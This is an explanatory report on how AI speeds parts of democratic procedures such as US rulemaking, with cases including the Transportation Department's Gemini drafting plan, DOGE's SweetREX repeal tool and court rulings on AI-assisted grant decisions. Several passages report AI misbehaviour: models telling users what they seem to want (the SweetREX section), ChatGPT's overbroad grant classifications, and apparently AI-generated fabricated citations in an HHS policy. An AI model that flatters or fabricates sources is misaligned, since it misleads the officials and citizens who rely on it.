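# How democratic institutions adapt when AI speeds up their own work

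## How long democratic procedures take and which parts AI speeds up

Democratic governments act through procedures, which are ordered steps that turn a proposal, a complaint or an application into a binding decision. A bill passes through several readings and votes before it becomes law. An agency that wants to regulate a chemical publishes its plan and reads public comments on it. In court, the losing side can usually appeal. A procedure's cycle time is the calendar time from its first step to a binding decision. Until recently, it depended mostly on how fast people could read, write, meet and decide.

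Civil servants now use artificial intelligence (AI), mainly language models like those behind ChatGPT, to summarise documents, sort applications and draft text. A model can draft a clause in a minute, but the committee that has to agree to it meets as often as before, and the next election stays on the same date. Every democracy that uses AI therefore has to work out what happens to a procedure when only some of its steps get faster.

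### Three kinds of speed

An old complaint about slow government is that law tends to change more slowly than the technology it has to govern. Lawyers call this the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no real oversight. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, still describe parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep up.

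Part of the difficulty is feedback delay, the time between acting and getting usable information about the effects. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm data leaves people exposed in the meantime.

Own-process acceleration, the speeding up of a government's internal steps such as drafting or deciding, is separate from the pacing problem. A tax office that answers letters in a day instead of a month has accelerated its own process, but the pacing problem remains if the tax code doesn't cover the product people are asking about. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Joe Croghan, an informatics official at the US National Institutes of Health, credits AI with getting projects to the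 point of failure within days rather than months. That speed is useful to a research body but has no bearing on whether the law on medical research is up to date.

Governments can also get faster at changing themselves. Every legal system has what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called rules of change, which are rules for making, amending or repealing other rules. Parliaments' standing orders and constitutions' amendment clauses contain such rules. But much institutional change happens without changing the law, as when officials redesign a form, replace a database or rewrite the guidance that caseworkers follow. If they repeatedly find a fault, make a change and test it, and each round makes them better at making the next change, they have a self-improvement loop.

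AI can speed up both an agency's decisions and changes to how it makes them. For example, a benefits agency might use AI to decide twice as many claims a week. It might also use AI to find out why its decisions go wrong, and revise its guidance every month instead of every five years. The agency would then be changing faster, even if each claim took as long as before. A bad change to the procedure affects every later decision, not just the people covered by one, and may make itself harder to undo.

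### Typical cycle times

Published figures on how long democratic procedures take are only roughly comparable because they measure from different starting points. For legislation, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Number and average length of co-decision procedures* (2024) and *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) cover two of the European Parliament's five-year terms. The OLP is the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree on one text. Feldman and Brandstater (2023) timed Canadian government bills. For regulations, *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, tracked 16 rules from start to finish. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) gives median times for federal trial courts, and Huckabee's *Ratification of Amendments to the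 U.S. Constitution* (1997) counts the days each amendment spent before the states.

| Procedure | What the clock covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election term | European Parliament, one election to the next | 5 years | European Parliamentary Research Service |
| Major statute, EU | Completed legislative procedure, 2019–24 term | 17 months on average at first reading, 39 at second | European Parliamentary Research Service |
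| Statute, Canada | Introduction to royal assent, just before the pandemic | Over 250 days on average | Feldman and Brandstater |
| Regulation, US | Start of work to final rule, 16 rules | About 4 years on average, from about 1 to nearly 14 | GAO |
| Civil case, US federal trial courts | Filing to end of case, year to June 2026 | Median 6.9 months, or 33.7 from filing to trial | U.S. Courts |
| Felony case, US federal trial courts | Filing to end of case, year to June 2026 | Median 7.4 months | U.S. Courts |
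| Constitutional amendment, US | Proposal by Congress to ratification by the states | 617 days on average, leaving out the 27th Amendment | Huckabee |

An EU law normally takes 17 months to pass. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), Parliament and the Council settled 86 percent of proposals at first reading in the 2019–24 term, mostly after private three-way negotiations with the European Commission.

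The regulation figure is the least certain, because GAO warned that its 16 rules do not represent all rules or agencies, and other counts differ widely. Most US regulations go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must consider public comments before finalising it. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median time from initial notice to final publication at 401 days and finds that 46 percent of rulemakings took less than a year. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports on a study by the advocacy group of that name, which found that economically significant rules finalised in 2016 took 3.8 years, nearly a whole presidential term. A workplace rule on silica dust took more than 19 years.

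These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the libertarian Cato Institute counts from the first public notice, while GAO counts from the start of work inside the agency. The samples also differ, but a good part of GAO's four years probably passes before anyone outside government has a text to read. That early stage is mostly research, analysis and drafting, which AI could shorten.

Court figures can also mislead because one court clearing a large batch of old cases can move the national median by a year or more. The drop in the median civil case from 22.5 months in the year to June 2025 to 6.9 months a year later therefore shouldn't be attributed to judges or software. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* lists 355,243 cases that ended in the year to September 2025. One court, in northern Florida, accounted for 148,428 of them,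 with a median age of 47.7 months. Fewer than 1% of the listed cases ended during a trial, so the figure of 33.7 months to trial applies to very few cases.

The 617-day average for amendments doesn't reflect how few proposals succeed. By September 1997, members of Congress had introduced 10,980 proposals to amend the Constitution. Congress had sent 33 of them to the states, which ratified 27, and USAFacts lists no ratifications since 1992. The average is also slightly misleading because Huckabee counts the ten amendments of the Bill of Rights separately, although the states ratified them on the same day. Counting them once lowers the mean to about 515 days and the median to 342. A proposal that already has broad support can be ratified in under a year, and the 26th Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, took 100 days. But few proposals win the required support of two-thirds of both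 houses and three-quarters of the states. Lawyers call this entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. Faster drafting does almost nothing to make the required support easier to win.

### Deliberate and accidental delay

Some of the delay is deliberate. *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, lists the usual gaps between the stages of a UK bill. The House of Commons normally leaves two weeks before second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, then a week or ten days before committee and another week before the report stage. The House of Lords adds two weekends, then 14 days, then 14 more, then three sitting days. These gaps total roughly ten weeks during which no debate on the bill is required.

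Waiting periods in the legislative process give members and outsiders time to read a bill, find its mistakes and organise against it. Comment periods serve a similar purpose for regulations. An appeal gives the losing side a second set of judges, and a fixed term gives a government time to act while ensuring that voters eventually get to judge it. These procedures all allow time for deliberation, the exchange of reasons among citizens or representatives before a collective decision. Defenders of slow procedure add that they support legitimacy, the acceptance of a decision as rightfully made, including by those who opposed it.

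Parliaments can waive such delays. The UK passed the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 through all its stages in one day, and Canada's Parliament did the same with some bills during the pandemic. The Institute for Government says that rushing laws leads to more legal errors and unintended consequences and gives the executive more power. A House of Lords committee has singled out the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which ministers rushed through to appear to act quickly after dogs attacked several children. The same committee wants emergency laws to make more use of sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless Parliament renews it.

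Other delays benefit nobody. US federal trial courts had 677 judgeships in every year from 2021 to 2026, while filings rose by almost 19 percent in the last of those years. Pending cases rose from 513,303 to 573,133. A backlog is work that has arrived but that nobody has dealt with yet. It builds up in front of the bottleneck, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole procedure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes accidental delays such as slow hiring and a budget process that begins a year and a half before the money becomes available, by which time the AI system an agency asked for may be obsolete.

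Clerical delays can reduce the time set aside for review. A major US rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after official publication, to give Congress time to review it. GAO found that the Department of Health and Human Services sometimes counted the 60 days from when the text went on public display instead, because its long rules could take weeks to process for publication. This left Congress less time to consider those rules.

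Often nobody knows how much of a process's time each part takes. In a 2009 review, GAO tried to find out how much time and staff agencies needed to meet procedural requirements, but the agencies could supply little data on either. An official who promises to cut only the useless part of a four-year process may therefore be unable to identify it.

Simple arithmetic shows why the distinction becomes more important once AI does some of the work. Let *p* be the share of a procedure's cycle time that goes to tasks AI can do, and let AI do those tasks *s* times faster. If the steps follow one another and the workload stays the same, then

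new cycle time = old cycle time × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

The steps that AI can't speed up limit how much time it can save overall, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. An imaginary procedure takes 100 days, with 40 days of drafting and paperwork and 60 days of notice periods. Doing the paperwork ten times faster would cut the total to 64 days, and even doing it instantly would only cut it to 60. The notice periods would then make up nearly all of the wait, and a minister in a hurry would see them as the obvious thing to cut next. If the 60 days were instead a queue for scarce judges, shortening it would be a pure gain, but that would take more judges or better systems, because faster drafting wouldn't shorten the queue.

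### Where governments use AI

Evidence is thinnest for the courts. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) traces judges' open use of AI to Colombia in 2023. In 2024, US federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom began consulting AI on the plain meaning of words in statutes, and in 2025 an appeals court in Washington, D.C. used ChatGPT to work out what counts as common knowledge. Judges may have no duty to disclose such use, so the known cases are a minimum.

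Legislatures use AI mainly to work with text. Schneier and Sanders say the first law written entirely by AI came from Brazil in 2023, and the French government has built a model to help its parliament with amendments. By the end of 2024, a fifth of state legislative staff in the US reported using AI, and the share is probably higher now. Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, said in October 2026 that staff there had proposed more AI experiments than the library had people to support.

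The executive is well ahead of both. Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses across 41 US federal agencies in the 2025 inventory, five times the 2023 number, though clearer reporting instructions explain some of the growth. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Only about half of the uses (1,818 of 3,611) had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Measured benefits are modest so far. A State Department official estimates that its chatbot saves each user about two hours a week, but this shortens a procedure only if the user's work was what held it up.

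Newer systems can take over more than desk work. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using other software. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. As of December, the best agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

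Officials disagree about how closely people should watch AI agents. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told the October conference that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the AI does, is "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Rojas would let agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping people in the loop. The delay from human checks is partly deliberate, because agencies chose to require them, and partly the result of now having too few people to do them.

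## Writing regulations: from a quick draft to a binding rule

Federal regulations help show how much time AI can save, because the dates of their main stages are public. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the US limit on fine particles in outdoor air, specks of soot and dust small enough to get deep into the lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took three years to change that one number. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page explanation, though the law requires a "concise general statement".

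### The stages of a federal rule

The EPA announced on June 10, 2021 that it would reconsider the limit, then 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Staff updated the agency's review of the health research, an outside committee of scientists examined their work, and officials drafted a proposal to lower the limit to between 9 and 10. The draft then went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules before the public sees them.

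The proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on January 27, 2023, and the public had until March 28 to comment. EPA staff read the comments, settled on a limit of 9, wrote their responses and sent the final text through White House review again. The agency announced the result on February 7, 2024. The rule was published four weeks later, and the new limit took effect on May 6.

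By then a group of states led by Kentucky had challenged the rule in court. In November 2025, under a new administration, the EPA itself asked the judges to strike it down. More than 20 months after publication, it was still unclear whether the rule would survive.

Few of these stages have a legal time limit. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the law behind notice-and-comment rulemaking, sets a minimum wait before a rule takes effect but no minimum comment period. Executive Order 12866, which has governed White House review since 1993, recommends at least 60 days for comments in most cases and limits how long OIRA's review can take.

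| Stage | Time set by law or executive order | Fine-particle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, research and draft | None | 596 days, including White House review |
| White House review of the draft | Up to 90 days, plus 30 with approval, or longer if the agency head asks | Part of the 596 days |
| Public comments | 60 days recommended in most cases | 60 days |
| Response to comments and final text | None, but a second White House review of up to 90 days | 344 days, including review and four weeks' wait for publication |
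| Delay before effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | 61 days |
| Court challenge | Usually six years to sue, but 60 days under the Clean Air Act | Filed in March 2024, undecided in November 2025 |

The rule took 1,061 days from announcement to effect. The comment period and the delay before effect, which exist to give people notice, took only 121 days. The other 940 went on research, drafting, argument inside the government, White House review and dealing with comments. It is not known how much of that time was spent writing, which AI can speed up, and how much was spent deciding. GAO found in 2009 that agencies rarely keep records of how this time is spent.

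### What a faster draft saves

Amdahl's law also gives the overall speed-up of a procedure whose steps follow one another:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is again the share of the total time that AI accelerates and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a rule takes 1,000 days, including 300 for drafting, and AI makes drafting 100 times faster. Drafting then takes 3 days, but the other stages still take 700, so the total falls to 703 days and the whole process is about 1.42 times faster. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in drafting speed, which cuts the total to 730 days. The second tenfold increase saves 27 more days, and a third would save less than three.

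To save more time, AI has to speed up more of the stages. If it helped with research and comments as well as drafting, and made 600 days of the work go ten times faster, the rule would take 460 days instead of 1,000. That gain is larger than in the first example, even though the tool is much slower.

The formula leaves out the time people need to check what the AI has written. If officials spent 150 days checking the three-day draft, the rule would take 853 days and half the saving would be gone. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that agencies should use language models only as fast as their staff can properly review the results. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, says they shouldn't use a model at all where checking an answer takes as much work as producing it. For example, an agency lawyer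 can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision that a model has cited, but checking a model's conclusion that the rule fits every relevant decision means doing the research again.

The formula also describes only one rule at a time. If an agency uses AI to write ten times as many drafts but has the same lawyers and White House reviewers, drafts will pile up awaiting review, and each rule could take longer than before.

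### The Transportation Department's 30-day target

The US Department of Transportation has gone furthest in planning to write rules with AI. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini model could draft regulations. ProPublica reported on the plan the next month, using internal records and interviews with six staff members. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for OIRA review, in 30 days.

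That target covers only the first row of the table. White House review, public comments, the response to them, the final text, the delay before the rule takes effect and any lawsuit all come afterwards. In the 1,000-day example, if drafting took 30 days instead of 300, the rule would still take 730 days. The 20 minutes are about a two-thousandth of those 30 days, and people would spend nearly all the rest deciding what the rule should do and checking that the draft does it.

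At the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens the comment period. One employee remembered that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey. Another recalled the presenter saying that most of what goes into the preambles, the long explanations before that text, is "word salad". The presenter also said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a rule. Even if that is right and Gemini's part takes no time, people would still have to do the other 10 to 20 percent, so the writing would be at most five to ten times faster.

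Employees objected that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, the existing statutes and the case law, and that a mistake in a transport rule can injure or kill people. One said their job would become proofreading "this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to catch mistakes just as it planned to produce more text. Zerzan didn't seem to be aiming for high quality, saying "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," according to the meeting notes.

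Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that AI would be making the decisions under this plan, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The quoted line about people monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions" came from a cybersecurity official talking about AI adoption in general, and the presenter did expect staff to finish the drafts. But a reduced staff with 30 days per rule might change very little of what the model wrote, and in that case AI would largely be making the decisions.

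The department's progress is hard to judge. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published. ProPublica didn't identify the rule, so outsiders can't check it for errors. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

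By July 2026 the department was discussing the use of AI at a later stage, the review of public comments. Smith (2026), in *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*, reports that Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping to digest tens of thousands of comments on complex rules. The timelines in the title are for writing software, and Smith gives no figures for rulemaking.

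Other agencies have started the same way. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposal, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report. This helps with sorting, but an agency has to answer the arguments in the comments, and it can't tell from a count of supporters and opponents whether one of the opponents has found a serious flaw.

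### SweetREX and repeal by default

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025, wanted to use AI to eliminate federal regulations. A leaked DOGE presentation from that summer proposed cutting half of them. The team's tool was called SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, based on documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom-of-information requests, describes how DOGE presented the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

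SweetREX was to go through all of HUD's regulations and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. Lawyers would review the recommendations and agency staff would formally make the final decision, but staff were instructed to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Anyone who disagreed had to say so in a spreadsheet and give a reason.

A default like this makes keeping a rule more work than repealing it, because a busy employee with hundreds of provisions to review can agree without effort but must argue for each objection. Language models also tend to give users the answer they seem to want. The HUD instructions set the goal of eliminating any provision that might be overreach or an unnecessary burden. If the model's prompts set the same goal, it is likely to recommend more repeals, and staff then start from those recommendations. Reviewers are supposed to catch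 the model's mistakes, but they are less independent where the model is most likely to be biased.

DOGE said that the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent. It estimated that AI analysis and review of more than 100,000 comments would take 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for legal and policy teams today. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the 36-hour baseline was "wildly incorrect" because reading and analysing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

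If the 36 hours are total staff time, they allow about 1.3 seconds per comment. Large batches of comments usually include many copies of the same letter, so staff don't have to read each one in full, but the figure still looks far too low. Even if it is correct, cutting 36 hours to 2.4 saves less than one working week in a procedure that can take years, which weakens DOGE's case. If the former official is right, the possible saving is much larger, but the 2.4-hour estimate also needs better evidence, because someone has to check that the summary hasn't missed anything important.

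It is unclear whether HUD ever used SweetREX. HUD didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool. A person familiar with the documents said that nobody could tell from a notice in the Federal Register whether SweetREX had recommended it. Public Citizen says it doesn't know whether DOGE used the tool. Ascher notes that the Treasury Department, by contrast, has reported a similar tool that can pick out regulations for repeal and draft the documents.

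### Why an agency has to give reasons

Repealing a regulation normally takes the same procedure as making one, and an agency has to justify both. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges have interpreted this as requiring reasoned decision-making, which means an agency has to consider the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence led to its choice.

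In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Transportation Department's 1981 repeal of a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Court found the repeal arbitrary, partly because the department hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. Under that decision, an agency loses if it relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also loses if its explanation is too implausible to attribute to a difference of opinion or to expertise. Later rulings add that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

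SweetREX's default conflicts with this. HUD staff had to justify keeping a provision, whereas a court would ask why it was removed. A spreadsheet column left empty because nobody objected wouldn't answer that question.

The requirement to give reasons limits how fast an agency can write a rule, because the reasons must exist when the agency decides. Its lawyers can't supply better ones after someone sues. The agency also has to find and respond to significant comments. Judges look for the agency's reasons in the preamble, so it is a poor place to save effort by accepting "word salad."

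An official in a hurry might still have reason to risk losing in court, because rushing a rule can save time on average. Suppose a careful rule takes 1,000 days and always survives in court, while a fast one takes 703 days and, if it loses, another 703 to redo. Leaving aside the time spent in court, the fast rule is quicker on average unless its chance of losing is above about 42 percent. But this calculation leaves out what happens before a court restores the earlier position, when companies may spend money complying with the rule or people may lose a protection. That harm falls largely on people outside the agency, which is one reason for having courts impose the requirement instead of leaving it to the agency's judgment.

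AI also makes it harder to know the reasons for a rule. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out that the explanation a model gives for its answer may not describe how it produced that answer. If a model's advice relied on a factor Congress had ruled out, an agency that followed it could break the law without knowing. The agency may not be able to find out, since it often buys the model from a company that keeps the training data secret.

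Human officials also hide their real reasons, or don't know them. Courts deal with this by checking that the agency followed proper procedures. The Regulatory Review gives reasons to doubt that the same solution would work for AI. Agencies have to rely on people, but they don't have to use AI. Officials also take oaths and have whistleblower protections, which encourage them to be honest.

The argument is stronger when a model chooses the outcome, for example by recommending which drugs to approve, than when an official has made the choice and uses a model to help write it up. The Regulatory Review also suggests that a model trained on racist posts would in some sense be taking race into account whenever an agency used it. By that standard, an official who had read the same posts would also be taking race into account. It would be more useful to test whether the model's answer changes when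 only race is changed in the input, which an agency can do without seeing the training data.

Testing could also help with comments. A model might summarise thousands of them in an afternoon, but the only sure way to check the summary is to read them all, which cancels the time saved. Ascher proposes running the model on comments from past rules and comparing the results with what staff found at the time. For a new rule, staff could pick a sample of comments they consider significant and see whether the model found them too. Ascher also wants officials to see the prompts behind any AI text they review, so they can tell whether someone led the model towards an answer.

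These checks would take days or weeks, and an agency could reuse some of the results for later rules. They would still leave a risk, because a new rule may attract an argument unlike any in the old records, and an agency can lose in court for missing one significant comment. Skerry (2026), in a memo for Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

### Court rulings so far

Two court rulings in 2026 give some idea of how judges will treat AI-assisted decisions, although both were about grants, not regulations. In May, District Judge Colleen McMahon blocked roughly $100 million in cuts that DOGE had arranged at the National Endowment for the Humanities (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million*, 2026). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked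 whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the model's answers when it cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context. McMahon rejected this and ruled that the model's classifications counted as the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test. The decision rested on free speech and equal protection, so it doesn't settle what the Administrative Procedure Act requires of an AI-drafted rule, but it does make it hard for an agency to blame its software. The saved prompts and answers also made the discrimination unusually easy to prove, since officials seldom write down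 an unlawful motive so plainly.

The other ruling came in August. In *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, federal judge Cooper (2026) temporarily stopped the Department of Health and Human Services from carrying out a new policy on teen pregnancy prevention grants. The department's notices inviting applications cited health studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which the judge called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration before the court, five of the seven cited articles couldn't be found as cited, and two of those appeared to be completely made up.

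The false citations were a small part of the case, and the judge didn't establish how they got into the policy. The policy had more basic problems. The department used terms such as "gender ideology" without defining them, required abstinence teaching without addressing evidence that it doesn't work, and departed from earlier policy without saying so. At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a milder reading of the new requirements, but the judge rejected it because it came from the lawyer, not the department. The ruling is preliminary, and the government had barely argued the merits. Still, correcting the citations wouldn't have saved the policy, because the department hadn't given adequate reasons for it.

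### Better tools or better incentives

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that AI could make agencies both more capable and easier to check. The argument starts from a problem Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governing railways, drugs or air pollution takes experts, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for judges, legislators and the public to follow what it does. US law has responded by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Each requirement made individual decisions easier to review, but together they made the whole system slow and difficult to understand. Caputo cites the fine-particle rule as an example.

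Until now, only scarce human experts could work through all this material. Caputo argues that AI reduces the labor required. An agency could use it to process comments and claims, while a court or a congressional committee could use it to ask questions about a large record, translate the technical parts and find the assumptions behind the conclusion. Overseers could then examine the agency's reasoning instead of just checking that it had completed the paperwork.

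Caputo proposes three legal changes to support this. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they used in a decision, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. They would have to follow a new procedure whenever a change to the system effectively changed the rule it applied. Courts would defer to agencies because they had audited their AI systems properly, not because of their expertise. Since one audit can cover thousands of decisions, Caputo expects the overall burden of procedure to fall.

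The second proposal could be difficult to apply. AI companies replace their models every few months, while a rule can take years to finish. Requiring notice and comment for every new version would leave agencies using obsolete systems, but exempting nearly all of them would let an agency change how it applied a rule without telling anyone. Whether the proposal works would depend largely on how courts define a "material" change, and on whether tests could show that a new version decides the same cases in the same way.

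In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), economist James Broughel argues that better tools won't help much if officials have no reason to use them well. He is replying to an essay by Caputo that describes bureaucracy as society's system for "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". Broughel says Caputo describes what an agency can make from its resources (its production function) but leaves out what the people involved want. Agencies often make the real decision before the public process starts. With AI, they could produce a more polished justification for it, and more rules, without deciding any better.

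Broughel also expects AI to make public comments less informative to agencies. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money, which suggested that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. In a GAO survey that Broughel cites, nearly all of 52 program offices said that comments had led to substantive changes in final rules. If a flood of AI-generated comments teaches agencies to ignore detailed ones, knowledgeable people will have less reason to write. Broughel concludes that agencies need institutional reforms that hold them accountable for results.

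In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives, that legal reform is probably necessary, and that greater capability may not bring more accountability. But Caputo thinks powerful AI could itself change the incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to inspect agency decisions directly. Officials have more reason to avoid weak arguments if they expect outsiders to find them within hours.

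The cases so far support Broughel's side of the argument about incentives. Zerzan wanted "good enough" rules in large numbers, and DOGE designed a review process that favoured repeal. Neither problem came from a lack of computing power. But Caputo is right that using AI can leave a clearer record than a conversation between officials, as the ChatGPT records did in the humanities case.

But the records came out because the grant recipients sued, and the SweetREX documents came out because Democracy Forward requested them under freedom-of-information law. HUD still hasn't said whether it used the tool. An outside group with an excellent AI model could analyse the prompts and drafts behind a new regulation in an afternoon, but only if the agency kept them and had to hand them over. Caputo's proposed dossier would help if agencies had to publish it with the draft rule, while people could still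 comment.

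## Receiving comments, complaints and lawsuits

AI models help the public write to officials, just as they help officials write rules. A tenant can have a chatbot find the right office, look up the law and turn a grievance into a formal complaint within minutes. An official still has to read the complaint, check the facts and answer it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini already involve dealing with government.

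### How a queue grows

Imagine an office that can close 100 cases a week and receives fewer than that. Some cases still have to wait, because they arrive in bunches and a few take much longer than the rest. Let *c* be the number of cases the office can close in a week, *a* the number that arrive, and *T* the average time in weeks that a case spends there, including the work on it. On average there are *aT* cases in the office, since *a* arrive each week and each stays for *T* weeks. A new case has to wait for those and then for its own turn, at 1/*c* of a week each, so *T* = (*aT* + 1)/*c*. Rearranging gives

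*T* = 1/(*c* − *a*).

The time therefore depends on how much capacity the office has to spare. With a capacity of 100 cases and a 40-hour week, the results are:

| Arrivals per week | Average time in the office | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 working hours | 4 |
| 90 | 4 working hours | 9 |
| 95 | 8 working hours | 19 |
| 99 | 40 working hours | 99 |
| 105 | Keeps rising | Grows by about 5 a week |

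Increasing arrivals from 80 to 95, a rise of less than 19 percent, quadruples the time. At 105 arrivals, the office falls about 260 cases behind in the first year, and the backlog keeps growing unless something changes.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that a single team handles them one at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones, that nobody gives up waiting, and that neither staff nor the public react to the length of the queue. Real offices break most of these assumptions. A campaign can deliver thousands of comments overnight, which makes delays worse than the formula predicts, while a manager can borrow staff or clear the easy cases first. The hours in the table don't describe any actual agency, but offices with little slack tend to slow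 down sharply after a small rise in demand.

Longer submissions have the same effect as more of them. If each case takes 10 percent more work, the office can close only 91 a week. If 80 cases arrive each week, the average time to close a case nearly doubles. If 95 arrive, which the office could just handle before, its backlog keeps growing.

### Surges that officials blame on AI

The length of submissions seems to be a more common problem so far than their number. Schmitz and colleagues used AI to search 12 countries for government services under strain, and checked the results by hand. They kept 84 of 2,288 candidates, all cases in which an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for a surge. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90 percent of these cases, and more numerous in 60 percent. In most cases, people used chatbots to write the text and then submitted it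 themselves. Some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

These cases don't show how common such surges are, or how much of each one AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 include yearly figures, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT existed. Officials can also recognise AI more easily in a long letter than in a form with short boxes, so the collection probably misses surges of ordinary-looking applications. Schmitz and colleagues found mostly moderate strain.

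Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles disputes with banks and lenders, rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2024, and reached 2.5 million in the first half of 2025, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*. The rise is hard to attribute to a single cause. AI may have contributed, but a scam that went viral on TikTok probably did too, and many of the complaints are legitimate.

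### Lawsuits without lawyers

US federal courts provide better evidence because their records show which plaintiffs had a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. "Pro se" is the legal term for people who represent themselves. The study compared cases filed before and after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

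Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33 percent of cases before that date and 16.94 percent after it. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, they brought 22.3 percent. The share had been almost flat for 15 years, then began rising by about three percentage points a year. It didn't clearly jump when ChatGPT came out, which is consistent with people adopting it gradually. The change in trend remained when Cohen-Sasson allowed for the pandemic, and a separate model still found an increase after allowing for differences between courts and types of case.

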